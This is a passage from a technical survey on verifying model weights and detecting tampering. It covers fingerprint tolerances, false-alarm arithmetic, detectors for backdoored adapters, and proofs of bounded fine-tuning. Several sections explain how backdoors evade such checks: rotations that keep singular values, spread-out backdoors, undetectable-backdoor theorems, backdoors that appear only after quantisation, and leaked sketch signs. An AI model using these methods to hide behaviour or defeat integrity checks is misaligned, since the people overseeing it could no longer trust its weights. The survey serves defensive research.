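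| Rotating between two matrices | Large | Same | Can change | No change beyond rounding |
| Moving one common factor between layers | Depends on the factor | Norms change, shape statistics don't | Same | No change beyond rounding |
| Moving a different factor for each unit | Depends on the factors | Norms and shape statistics change | Can change | No change beyond rounding |

Loosening the tolerance on ΔW until it accepts a change of 141 per cent would make the check useless. It is better to undo the harmless change first. For a reordering, the checker can match each row of the copy with the most similar row of the baseline. For a rotation, the R that brings the baseline closest to the copy is R = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of WW₀ᵀ.

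A rotation of width 4,096 has more than eight million adjustable numbers, so fitting one can also absorb part of a real change. To test for this, the checker can multiply the copy's next matrix by the same R. If the change was only a rotation, the result will match the baseline's next matrix, apart from rounding. If it doesn't match, either the change affects the model's behaviour or it is a rotation that other software is supposed to reverse.

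### One alarm among 224 matrices

A language model with 32 layers and seven weight matrices per layer has 224 matrices to check. Suppose the checker tests each one with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If the results are independent, the chance that a clean model raises at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99²²⁴ ≈ 0.895

Almost 90 per cent of clean models would fail, with an average of 2.2 alarms each. Testing five statistics per matrix would make a false alarm practically certain.

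To keep the rate for the whole model at 1 per cent, the checker can divide it by the number of tests:

0.01 / 224 ≈ 0.0000446

Each matrix then has a false-alarm rate of about one in 22,400. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, keeps the overall rate at or below 1 per cent even when the results aren't independent. If deviations among clean models followed a normal distribution, the correction would raise the limit for each matrix only from 2.3 to 3.9 standard deviations above the average. But few checkers know whether the distribution is normal that far from the average, and nobody is likely to have the 22,400 clean models needed to find out.

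A more practical method tests only the matrix that deviates most in each model. The checker measures how many standard deviations each of the 224 matrices is from its own clean average and sets a limit on the largest value. Because this is one test per model, it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and about a hundred clean variants are enough to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The method also accounts for how matrices in the same model tend to move together.

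Repeating a check over time raises the chance of a false alarm, just as checking more matrices does. *servseal*'s test of 5,000 sampled tokens had a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. A user who ran it every week on an unchanged service would have a 93 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Repeating the test with fresh samples after each alarm would remove most false alarms.

### What zero false alarms in 50 means

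Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported no false alarms among 50 clean test adapters for each family of models. This result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5.8 per cent. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which is still 5 per cent when *p* is 5.8 per cent. This value of *p* is the 95 per cent upper bound, and it is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean models tested.

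| Clean models tested, with no false alarms | 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

The 150 clean adapters from all three families give an upper bound of 2 per cent on the three detectors' average false-alarm rate. The 400 clean adapters used to fit each detector don't count towards this bound, because a detector can fit its training examples well and still fail on new ones.

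The bound also applies only to adapters like those in the test. All 50 clean test adapters came from four collections of training data that had also supplied calibration adapters. Adapters trained on legal documents or poetry might have quite different statistics, and testing more adapters from the same four collections would not show how often the detector flags them.

### When most alarms are wrong

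Suppose a public repository holds 100,000 adapters and one in 1,000 is poisoned. A detector finds 97 per cent of the poisoned ones and flags 2 per cent of the clean ones, which is close to what the first LoRA detector achieved. It will flag 97 of the 100 poisoned adapters and 1,998 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only 4.6 per cent of its 2,095 alarms will be correct.

In general, if a share π of the models are harmful, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*,

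share of alarms that are right = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*)

| Share of models that are harmful | 2% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 99% |

Both columns assume a detection rate of 97 per cent. When harmful models are rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the last few percentage points of detection. If one model in 1,000 is harmful, a detector needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent for half of its alarms to be correct. Showing that it has such a rate takes a test on about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. The LoRA study does not include such a test.

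The detector in this example is still useful because it reduces 100,000 adapters to 2,095 and misses only three of the poisoned ones. An alarm doesn't prove that an adapter is poisoned, but someone can follow it up with a slower test, such as running the adapter or asking its developer for the training data. If the second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 70 per cent of the adapters that failed both would be poisoned. Another statistic computed from the same matrices would help much less, because an unusual but harmless adapter is likely to fail both tests.

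The same arithmetic applies to a user checking one download. How seriously they should take an alarm depends on how suspicious the file already was. The same deviation deserves more attention in a model from a recently breached server than in an ordinary release.

### Why AUROC doesn't supply a cut-off

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks harmful models above clean ones, but a user has to decide about one model at a time. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and be very different to use. Imagine testing both on 100 clean and 100 backdoored models:

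- Detector A gives five clean models higher scores than every backdoored one, and the other 95 clean models lower scores than every backdoored one.
- Detector B gives five backdoored models lower scores than every clean one, and the other 95 backdoored models higher scores than every clean one.

A and B both have an AUROC of 0.95. With the right cut-off, B finds 95 per cent of the backdoored models without a false alarm. A can't find any backdoored model without also flagging at least 5 per cent of the clean ones. In the repository above, fewer than 2 per cent of the models it flagged would be backdoored.

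Even a perfect AUROC shows only that a suitable cut-off exists for the tested models, not what it is. Pitzalis and colleagues deliberately avoided choosing one by using the known number of backdoored test adapters, so that their accuracy figures would measure only how well the scores separate the two groups.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues chose their cut-off in advance. They held back a fifth of the calibration adapters, and if the clean and poisoned scores didn't overlap, they put the cut-off a quarter of the way from the highest clean score to the lowest poisoned one. This cut-off depends heavily on two extreme adapters. If the scores overlapped, they would have chosen the cut-off that maximised Youden's J, the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate.

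Youden's J suits a test in which half of the models are poisoned, but not a repository where few are. A cut-off with 97 per cent detection and 2 per cent false alarms has a J of 0.95, while a stricter one with 90 per cent detection and 0.1 per cent false alarms has a J of 0.899. Among the 100,000 adapters, the stricter cut-off would detect 90 of the 100 poisoned ones instead of 97, but with about 100 false alarms instead of 1,998. Most people who had to investigate the alarms would prefer the stricter cut-off.

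### Calibrating on clean variants

A checker who has a baseline but no harmful examples can still set a cut-off, by measuring what honest changes do:

1. List the changes to accept, such as conversion to NVFP4 with a particular tool, or fine-tuning with a particular method on a stated amount of data.
2. Apply each of them to the baseline many times, varying the data, random seeds and hardware as they would vary in practice.
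3. Compute the final score for every variant, including any step that picks out the worst matrix.
4. Set a separate cut-off for each kind of change, at the highest score among its clean variants or slightly above.
5. Measure the false-alarm rate on clean variants that played no part in the earlier steps.

If *n* clean variants and a new honest copy come from the same source, the new copy has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of scoring highest. Using the top score of 99 variants as the cut-off therefore gives an expected false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent, whatever the distribution of the scores.

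Step 4 sets a separate cut-off for each format, which keeps each tolerance tight. A single limit would let a bfloat16 copy deviate from its baseline by as much as a 4-bit copy, almost 60 times the bfloat16 noise floor.

Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) did the most careful calibration of this kind in *TAO*, though for a model's computations rather than its stored weights. They wanted to verify that a remote machine had run a model correctly, allowing for differences between GPUs. They ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of GPU and compared the results of every operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, between each pair of GPUs. For each operation, they recorded the whole distribution of differences, took the largest values across all pairs and inputs, and multiplied them by three as a safety margin.

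The resulting limits raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, which puts the 95 per cent upper bound on the false-alarm rate at 0.3 per cent. They were also 100 to 1,000 times tighter than limits derived from worst-case rounding theory. An honest machine can't exceed the theoretical limits, but they are loose enough that a dishonest one could cheat and stay within them.

Yao and colleagues measured how much room the limits leave for tampering by simulating an attacker who knew the limits and altered the model's intermediate results to change its answer without exceeding them. Against the loosest theoretical limit, which assumes the worst case for every rounding error, the attack succeeded in up to 59 per cent of attempts on BERT-large, a language model from 2018. Against a tighter theoretical limit that allows for errors partly cancelling, it failed on BERT-large but still succeeded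 in up to 2.4 per cent of attempts on Qwen3-8B. It never succeeded against the calibrated limits.

However, the threefold margin let attackers get closer to their chosen answers. On Qwen3-8B, failed attacks aimed at the easiest answers to reach closed 11 per cent of the gap with the margin, compared with 4 per cent without it. These results come from 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the honest differences would be much larger, and so would the limits.

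Yao and colleagues could calibrate once because their model stayed the same. A developer who updates a model regularly has to recalibrate. The false-alarm rate of MIST, the detector that simulates honest updates, rose from 0 to 15 per cent after one more honest update. Recalibrating from the latest accepted version solves this, but a model that changes by slightly less than the tolerance at each update can then end up far from where it started without raising an alarm. To catch that, the developer also has to keep the original baseline and set a separate limit on the total change from it.

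## Harmful changes that a fingerprint misses

A tolerance accepts every change that stays within it, however harmful. A fingerprint can also miss changes far larger than any sensible tolerance, because they don't alter the statistics it records.

### Many matrices with the same summary

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights takes up 268,435,456 bits, and a summary of five 32-bit statistics takes up 160 bits. On average, each possible summary therefore matches at least 2 to the power 268,435,296 different matrices.

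A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long, nearly as short as a fingerprint, so many matrices share each hash too. But nobody knows how to find a second file with a given hash, whereas swapping two rows of a matrix changes the matrix without changing its norms, singular values or kurtosis.

A small change to a matrix of 16,777,216 weights has to satisfy only about five equations to keep five statistics constant. Pitzalis and colleagues compute 512 descriptors for a matrix of this size, but keeping all of them constant still leaves more than 16.7 million independent ways to change the weights.

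Most of the matrices with a given summary would make the model produce nonsense, so counting them doesn't prove that a working but harmful one exists. However, fine-tuning can add a backdoor with few adjustable numbers. Researchers have trained working backdoors with rank-16 LoRA adapters, and an adapter of that rank has only 131,072 adjustable numbers for this matrix. Random projections that the checker keeps secret make such a change harder to design, because an attacker can't tell which changes the projections would miss.

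### Rotations that keep every singular value

Some quantisation tools rotate one matrix and apply the reverse rotation elsewhere, so that the two cancel. A rotation with nothing to cancel it changes what the model computes, but the singular values still stay the same. If the baseline is W₀ = UΣVᵀ and R is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then

RW₀ = (RU)ΣVᵀ

RU is also orthogonal, so this is the singular value decomposition of the new matrix, with the same Σ as before.

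Orthogonal fine-tuning is an ordinary training method that learns R instead of adjusting the weights freely. According to *Reparameterized LLM Training via Orthogonal Equivalence Transformation* (2025), it offers a good balance between adapting to a new task and retaining what the model originally learned. Somebody could also use it to train a model on harmful examples, and each adapted matrix would keep its spectral norm, stable rank and effective rank.

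Multiplying W₀ by a rotation on one side can't produce every matrix with the same singular values, but *HOFT* (2025) points out that multiplying by a rotation on each side can. A stored list of singular values therefore can't distinguish W₀ from any matrix produced this way.

The singular values stay exactly the same only if the trained matrices are exactly orthogonal. *Spectral Adapter* (2024), which rotates only the leading singular directions, describes two ways to train such a matrix. The Cayley formula guarantees an exact rotation:

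R = (I + Q)(I − Q)⁻¹, where Qᵀ = −Q

For a two-by-two Q with −0.1 and 0.1 off the diagonal, R turns every input by 11.4 degrees without stretching it. The alternative is a penalty that discourages departures from orthogonality but doesn't forbid them. R might then end up as I + Q, for example, which turns inputs by 5.7 degrees but also stretches them by 0.5 per cent.

| Training method | Singular values of the adapted matrix |
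|---|---|
| One exact rotation, RW₀ | Same |
| Exact rotations on both sides | Same |
| Exact rotation of the leading singular directions | Same |
| Rotation kept approximately orthogonal by a penalty | Nearly the same |
| Rotation plus a trained scale factor for each row | Generally different |

Storing the rotated matrix in bfloat16 adds rounding error. For the random matrix used earlier, this error would change each singular value by at most about 0.0042, so a tolerance that accepts the original matrix converted to bfloat16 would also accept the rotated one.

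The difference matrix shows the rotation clearly. If R turns every output by an angle θ, then

relative weight change = 2 sin(θ/2)

A rotation of 8 to 12 degrees changes the weights by 14 to 21 per cent, as much as DialoGPT's layers differ from GPT-2's. Comparing singular directions would also reveal many rotations.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't impose this constraint, although it often comes close to satisfying it. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) explains this by arguing that rotating singular directions requires a much smaller change to the weights than changing singular values does. But the rotations it considers cancel between consecutive matrices, so they can't explain how fine-tuning changes behaviour. It also says that moving the singular values by an amount proportional to a small step η gives ΔW a squared Frobenius norm proportional to η, when the norm is actually proportional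 to η², the same order as for a rotation. Rotations do have an advantage under weight decay, which penalises large weights, because they leave the total size of the weights unchanged.

The singular values don't always stay the same, either. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) examined attention and feed-forward matrices from randomly chosen layers and found that fine-tuning consistently raised the largest singular values while leaving the rest almost unchanged. *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* associates the larger shifts it found with fine-tuning data that differ greatly from the original training data. Checking a model against a stored spectral norm will therefore detect some fine-tunes, but not reliably.

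### Small edits with large effects

An edit ΔW changes the output for an input *x* by ΔW*x*, so a small edit can change the output a lot if *x* is long and points in a direction that ΔW amplifies strongly. Suppose a model's last matrix has 128,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns, with entries whose standard deviation is 0.02, which gives it a Frobenius norm of about 458. The model's internal state might have a length of 64 when it reaches this matrix. An edit with a spectral norm of 0.1 could then raise one token's score by 6.4, multiplying that token's odds by about 600, with a relative weight change of only 0.02 per cent.

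Rounding to bfloat16 alone would change the same matrix by about 0.17 per cent, so the edit would raise the Frobenius norm of ΔW by less than 1 per cent. The spectral norm detects the edit much better, because rounding alone gives a value of about 0.014 and the edit's value is seven times larger. After conversion to NVFP4, however, the noise has a spectral norm of about 0.8, and neither measure detects the edit.

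Backdoored adapters can also be small. For Llama-3.2-3B, the rank-16 updates that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues examined contain only 327,680 numbers per adapter, or about one for every 10,000 weights in the model. Norms alone separated these adapters poorly from clean ones.

Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025) tested an even narrower edit in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. DFBA, one of the attacks in their tests, alters a single neuron in each layer except the last. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the altered model gave every image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. The researchers also describe attacks that change a few vulnerable bits of a model in memory.

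But an edit to so few neurons can stand out locally. Four defences that prune suspicious neurons reduced DFBA's success rate from 100 per cent to below 10 per cent. Two of five defences based on fine-tuning left it at 100 per cent. The share of weights an attack changes is therefore a poor guide to how hard the attack is to find or remove.

### Attackers who know the detector

DFBA was one of 12 existing attacks that Xu, Koffas and colleagues tested against 17 defences. Many of these attacks used triggers that people can't easily see, or made the model's activations for triggered images resemble those for ordinary ones. The weights still gave them away. Measuring how strongly each neuron reacted to the trigger showed that a few neurons in the backdoored models stood out sharply. (A defender can't use this measurement directly, because it requires the trigger.)

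On CIFAR-10, every older attack failed against at least one of the nine defences that prune or fine-tune the weights. The researchers then designed an attack to withstand these defences by spreading the backdoor across many neurons. Its average success rate stayed between roughly 85 and 93 per cent. The most effective defence fine-tunes the model while shrinking unusually large weights. It cut the success rate of every older attack to 24 per cent or less, but the new attack still succeeded nearly 80 per cent of the time.

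One of the older attacks did better on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, where it kept an average success rate of 87 per cent against the three defences tested. A fingerprint is meant to detect a change, whereas the nine defences are meant to remove a backdoor and don't subtract a trusted baseline. Spreading a backdoor across many neurons could make statistics such as concentration less informative, but ΔW would still be nonzero.

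Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about their LoRA detector, and they leave robustness against one who does as an open problem. They expect that evading the detector would also make the backdoor less effective, but they don't measure by how much. Their perfect test results therefore apply only to backdoors that weren't designed to evade the detector's 20 statistics. Yao and colleagues did test their own method against a simulated attacker who knew the limits.

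### What the undetectability theorems say

Some backdoors have proofs that no feasible test can find them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, gave the first formal treatment. In their setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. A backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish the company's backdoored models from honestly trained ones with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input, which is the usual formal meaning of "feasible".)

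The results depend on what the defender can see and on which cryptographic problems are hard.

| What the defender has | Which models | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Classifiers from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | At least one of two lattice problems is hard, even for quantum computers |
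| All the weights and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU features | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and almost all modern cryptography requires such functions to exist. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Sparse PCA here means deciding whether random vectors vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs.

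The first theorem is the most damaging for reference probes. Even a defender who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't feasibly find an input on which they disagree. So recording more outputs from a trusted baseline won't help, however the checker chooses the inputs. But the theorem doesn't cover defenders who inspect the weights. The backdoor requires extra components in the network, and Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the model might find them.

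The cosine theorem does cover a defender who reads everything, provided that ordinary inputs don't lie too close to the boundary between the two classes. The company can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data, because it tampers only with the source of random numbers. No statistic that a computer can feasibly calculate could reveal the tampering, including the norms and singular values from the earlier sections.

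These theorems compare a backdoored model with the models that honest training might have produced, whereas a weight fingerprint compares it with one particular clean model. If a user holds the clean weights and somebody substitutes a backdoored version, the hash changes, and the user can subtract one set of weights from the other to find a nonzero ΔW under any cryptographic assumption.

Subtracting one model's weights from the other's may still not explain why they differ. In the cosine network, the first layer consists of random numbers. If two training runs use different random numbers, their first layers will differ by about 141 per cent, whether or not one of the models has a backdoor. A user who expected an identical copy should reject the file, but one who had agreed to a fresh training run could not tell from the size of the difference whether the model had a backdoor.

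*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to pre-trained image classifiers. Its clean reference is the pre-trained model with random noise added to some of its weights. The paper proves that distinguishing a backdoored model from this reference is at least as hard as sparse PCA. Having the original weights doesn't seem to help, because subtracting them from the clean reference leaves pure noise, while subtracting them from the backdoored model leaves noise with a faint hidden pattern. The checker can see that the weights changed but can't feasibly tell whether the change includes a backdoor.

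Even so, an honest publisher has no obvious reason to add random noise to a finished model, and a user with the original could reject both versions. Probes might also detect the change. The backdoored models were between 1.5 and about 8 percentage points less accurate than the clean ones. A drop of 1.5 points means that at least 1.5 per cent of ordinary images received a different label, so testing 300 of them would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing a change.

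This loss of accuracy also weakens the link between the proof and the tested models. The proof requires the noisy reference to behave like the original. If it does, the backdoored models' lower accuracy helps to distinguish them from the reference. If the noise caused the loss, the reference doesn't meet that requirement. The guarantee concerns the limit of very wide layers, so it may hold there without describing these models accurately.

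Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a stronger kind of undetectability, in which even a test with unlimited computing power has at most a small advantage over guessing when it tries to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. That limit shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The result applies to deep networks, but only if the first layer is random and stays fixed during training, the remaining layers don't stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much, and the network's inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor is also a different kind, which lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output.

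The 2022 cosine construction plants an undetectable backdoor, but the backdoor gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. An attacker without the secret key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than the backdoor.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition of undetectability to language models, with a defender who can read all the weights. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, its construction relies on a form of program obfuscation that is still far from practical, and even the honest models must contain obfuscated circuits. None of these results shows that someone could hide a backdoor this way in an ordinary language model today.

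*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the defender's favour for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If training can teach the model to recognise triggers from those examples, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and reconstruct the rule for recognising triggers.

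Experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters were consistent with this. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when learning it would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem. However, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, so the result is more useful for investigating a known backdoor than for discovering one. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the random numbers.

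### Behaviour that appears only after quantisation

Many users convert the model file they receive to a 4-bit format before running it, and the converted copy can behave differently. The published file may match its pinned hash and pass every test at full precision, while the converted copy does something harmful.

This can happen because rounding magnifies small differences. Suppose a tool rounds each weight to the nearest hundredth. Weights of 0.0149 and 0.0151 differ by only 0.0002, but they round to 0.01 and 0.02, which are 50 times as far apart. A full-precision model can therefore be well within a tolerance of a clean one and still become very different from it after conversion.

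Comparing the local copy with the published file may not reveal the problem. If the user repeats the conversion, the result matches the local copy exactly, because nobody tampered with it. Each weight has moved only as far as ordinary rounding would move it, so the copy also passes a check that limits individual errors or their Frobenius norm.

The spectral norm might reveal more. With independent errors, NVFP4 rounding of the 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gave ΔW a Frobenius norm of about 7.9 and a spectral norm of about 0.25. If errors with the same Frobenius norm all lined up along a single direction, the spectral norm would also be about 7.9, or about 32 times larger. An unusually high spectral norm would show that the rounding errors do not behave like random noise. But the checker first has to measure the normal noise from the same tool, and a harmful pattern weaker than that noise would still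 pass.

A user who has an older full-precision version they trust can make a better comparison by converting both versions with the same tool and settings, then subtracting one converted copy from the other. In the rounding example, the difference would be 0.01 instead of 0.0002. If the publisher has released a legitimate update in the meantime, the difference will include those changes too, and it won't show which changes are harmful.

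| Comparison | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Published file with its pinned hash | Whether anyone changed the file after the publisher released it |
| Local copy with a repeated conversion | Tampering or errors during or after conversion |
| Local copy minus the published file | Rounding errors with an unusual pattern |
| Published file minus a trusted older version | Changes at full precision, which may be within the tolerance |
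| Converted file minus the converted older version | Changes in the form that the user will run |

The last two comparisons require a trusted older version. Without one, the full-precision file and the local copy both come from the same publisher, and a difference between them may just be ordinary rounding.

Probes can compare the behaviour of the original model and the converted copy. A harmful behaviour that appears on many ordinary prompts should be fairly easy to find, but one that needs a rare trigger would almost certainly be missed. Counting changed outputs isn't enough to identify a harmful change, because honest quantisation also changes many of them. The user has to read the new answers and run any safety tests on the converted copy itself.

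## Secret random projections and proofs of bounded change

An attacker has to know which statistics a fingerprint contains before designing a change that preserves them. A checker can prevent such a design by choosing the statistics at random and keeping the choice secret.

Suppose a checker instead stores the sum of every row and column of a matrix. Somebody could add 1 to both diagonal entries of any two-by-two block and subtract 1 from the other two without changing any of the sums. *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) points out that large matrices allow more of these patterns, because the number of sums grows with the width and the number of entries grows with its square. A matrix of width 4,096 has 16,777,216 entries but only 8,192 row and column sums.

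### Sums with secret signs

The checker can multiply each of the baseline's weights by a secret random sign, +1 or −1, add up the results and store the total. Later, they apply the same signs to the copy and subtract the stored total. The baseline's weights cancel, which leaves

Z = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + …

Here the *d*s are the entries of ΔW and the *s*s are their signs. If whoever changed the weights didn't know the signs, each *s* averages zero, and so does the product of any two different ones. But the square of a sign is always 1. Therefore

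average of Z = 0

Z² = (*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …) + (cross terms such as 2*s*₁*s*₂*d*₁*d*₂)

average of Z² = *d*₁² + *d*₂² + … = squared Frobenius norm of ΔW

In the two-by-two example, Z is a sum of four random signs. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, six give 0, eight give 2 or −2, and two give 4 or −4. The average of Z² is (8 × 4 + 2 × 16)/16 = 4, which is the squared norm of the change. A single sum would be 0, and so miss the change, three times in eight, but a thousand sums with separate signs would practically never all be 0.

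Alon, Matias and Szegedy (1996), in *The space complexity of approximating the frequency moments*, used such sums to estimate statistics of data streams too long to store. They showed that the variance of Z² is at most twice the square of its average. The average of 1,000 independent values of Z² therefore has a relative standard deviation of at most

√(2/1,000) ≈ 4.5 per cent

The error in the norm itself is about half that, because the norm is the square root.

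A thousand four-byte sums take 4 kilobytes per matrix, compared with 34 megabytes for the matrix itself in a 16-bit format. A secret key can generate the signs, so nobody has to store them. Computing the sums takes more computation than hashing, about 17 billion additions per matrix.

In return, the checker can measure the size of ΔW without keeping the baseline's weights, which cannot be done from norms and singular values alone. The earlier pair diag(3, 1) and diag(3, −1) have the same singular values, but every signed sum changes by 2 or −2, and squaring that change gives 4, the correct squared norm of ΔW.

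The sums measure only the total size of the change, not its purpose, and they can't detect an edit far below the rounding noise. Reordering the hidden units would look like an enormous change, and a checker who has kept only the sums can't match up the rows to undo the reordering.

*RADAR* (2021) protects weights in memory. It divides 8-bit weights into groups, adds up each group with plus or minus signs set by a secret key, and reduces the sum to a two-bit signature. It then recomputes the signatures as the weights arrive from the cache and compares them with the originals. Two bits can reveal a change but not measure it, so this design is better suited to detecting bit flips than to checking fine-tuning.

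### If the signs leak

An attacker who knows all the signs can keep the stored totals unchanged by satisfying only 1,000 linear equations, with 16,777,216 weights to adjust. Changes that satisfy these equations can be of any size, and the checker will estimate their size as zero. The stored totals also need protection, because an attacker who can overwrite them can substitute the altered copy's totals.

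An attacker can also learn about the signs gradually by submitting one altered copy after another and seeing the checker's estimate for each. Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that no linear sketch, the general name for a set of sums like these, stays accurate on a polynomial number of inputs chosen this way. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026) shows that a sketch with random Gaussian multipliers instead of signs stays accurate for a number of queries proportional to its number of sums, even if the attacker sees the sums. With a carefully randomised estimator, it can stay accurate for roughly the square of that number. Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proved that no method of answering can handle substantially more queries at a fixed accuracy.

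For 1,000 sums, the square is a million, though the theorems omit constant factors. A user who checks a few downloads and keeps the results private is at little risk from this. A public service that scored anyone's uploads would have to replace its signs occasionally. To do so, it would need either the baseline's weights or spare sets of sums computed before it discarded those weights.

### Freivalds' check

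The checker can also multiply a single matrix by a secret vector *s*, store the product W₀*s*, and later compare it with W*s*. The difference, ΔW*s*, has one entry per row, so it shows whether and which rows have changed. If the entries of *s* are random signs, the squared length of ΔW*s* equals the squared Frobenius norm of ΔW on average.

This technique comes from Rūsiņš Freivalds, who in 1977 wanted to verify a matrix product without repeating the multiplication. His method checks whether AB = C by choosing a random vector *r* and comparing A(B*r*) with C*r*. For matrices of width 4,096, this takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion. If C is wrong, a random vector of zeros and ones misses the error with a probability of at most 1/2, so the probability that ten vectors all miss it is at most 1/1,024. *Maverick* (2026) gives a stronger bound for arithmetic in a finite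 field, where numbers wrap round at a fixed limit. If the vector's entries are uniformly random, the probability of a miss is at most one divided by the number of elements in the field.

*Slalom* (2018) uses the check on a running neural network. A trusted processor hands the large multiplications to a faster machine that it doesn't trust. For an input *x* and a claimed output *y* = *x*W, it tests whether

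*ys* = *x*(W*s*)

The trusted processor has already computed W*s* from the correct weights, so the test takes 8,192 multiplications for a matrix of width 4,096, instead of nearly 17 million. *Maverick* notes that without this precomputation, checking a single matrix-vector product this way saves no computation.

If someone alters the weights in the untrusted machine's memory, the test will almost certainly fail on any input for which the product changes. The trusted processor must keep *s* secret from the machine but can reuse it, and the chance of a miss grows at most in proportion to the number of checks. These bounds also assume exact arithmetic. With ordinary floating-point numbers, the two sides differ slightly even when the weights are correct, so the checker needs a tolerance again.

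### Proving a limit on hidden weights

A developer who refuses to show the weights to anyone can still publish a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. But *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that an auditor can't multiply hidden weights by a random vector using the commitment alone. The auditor needs the weights, authenticated parts of them, or some other proof.

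Zero-knowledge proofs convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Shang and Chen (2026) use them for a goal they call fine-tuning integrity. The verifier first sets a limit on the change to each matrix. The developer then commits to the base model and the fine-tuned one, and proves that every difference matrix is within its limit. There are three kinds of limit:

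- For a limit on the Frobenius norm, the developer proves that random projections of ΔW are small enough.
- For a limit on rank, they prove that ΔW has at most the stated rank, using commitments to polynomials that encode the matrices.
- For a limit on the number of altered weights, they commit to a list marking which weights changed, then prove that the list is short enough and that it accounts for the whole of ΔW.

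The table gives results for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Shang and Chen tried 500 times to pass off each kind of violation as compliant.

| Limit | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to produce | Violation | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm, with 40 projections | 67 KB | 0.39 ms | 19.2 s | Norm 1.5 times the limit | 498 of 500 |
| Rank 8 | 2.2 KB | 0.02 ms | 28.6 s | Rank 16 | 500 of 500 |
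| 100 altered weights | 15 KB | 0.10 ms | 49.4 s | 500 altered weights | 500 of 500 |

Proof sizes hardly changed between widths of 1,024 and 8,192, while the time to produce a proof roughly quadrupled each time the width doubled. A proof of the norm limit from a general-purpose proof system was only 192 bytes, but would take about 11 hours to produce.

The verification times are probably too low because they come from a Python prototype that only simulates the polynomial commitments. Another version of the paper, which describes real commitments, gives 14 milliseconds for a norm proof, 5 for a rank proof and 9 for a proof about altered weights. These would still be fast enough for a check before deployment.

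Shang and Chen also fine-tuned GPT-2 with rank-8 LoRA adapters and proved limits for the whole model. The proof took 6.2 minutes to produce, 10.5 milliseconds to verify and 1.7 megabytes to store, compared with 216 megabytes for the full difference between the models. However, a developer could send the adapters instead of the full difference. Rank-8 adapters for the 48 attention matrices contain 589,824 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes in a 16-bit format, which is smaller than the proof. The benefit of the proof is therefore secrecy, and a developer willing to reveal the adapters could publish them instead.

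Most of the 1.7 megabytes covers the 24 feed-forward matrices. Shang and Chen report changes to these matrices with Frobenius norms of up to 2.9, against a limit of 3.0. This is odd, because training adapters on the attention matrices normally leaves all other matrices exactly as they were, which a hash could confirm.

### How firm the norm limit is

The random projections in these proofs don't have to stay secret, as long as nobody could predict them before the developer committed to both models. Forty projections estimate the squared norm only to within √(2/40), or 22 per cent. This catches most updates whose norm is 1.5 times the limit, since their squared norm is 2.25 times the squared limit, but an update slightly over the limit will often pass.

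The other version of the paper claims that an update more than 10 per cent over the limit passes with a probability below 2⁻³⁰. A test that strict would need about 2,000 projections if it also accepted half of the updates exactly at the limit. That number is hard to reconcile with the stated proof size of 20 to 40 kilobytes, because a proof with only 40 projections took 67 kilobytes.

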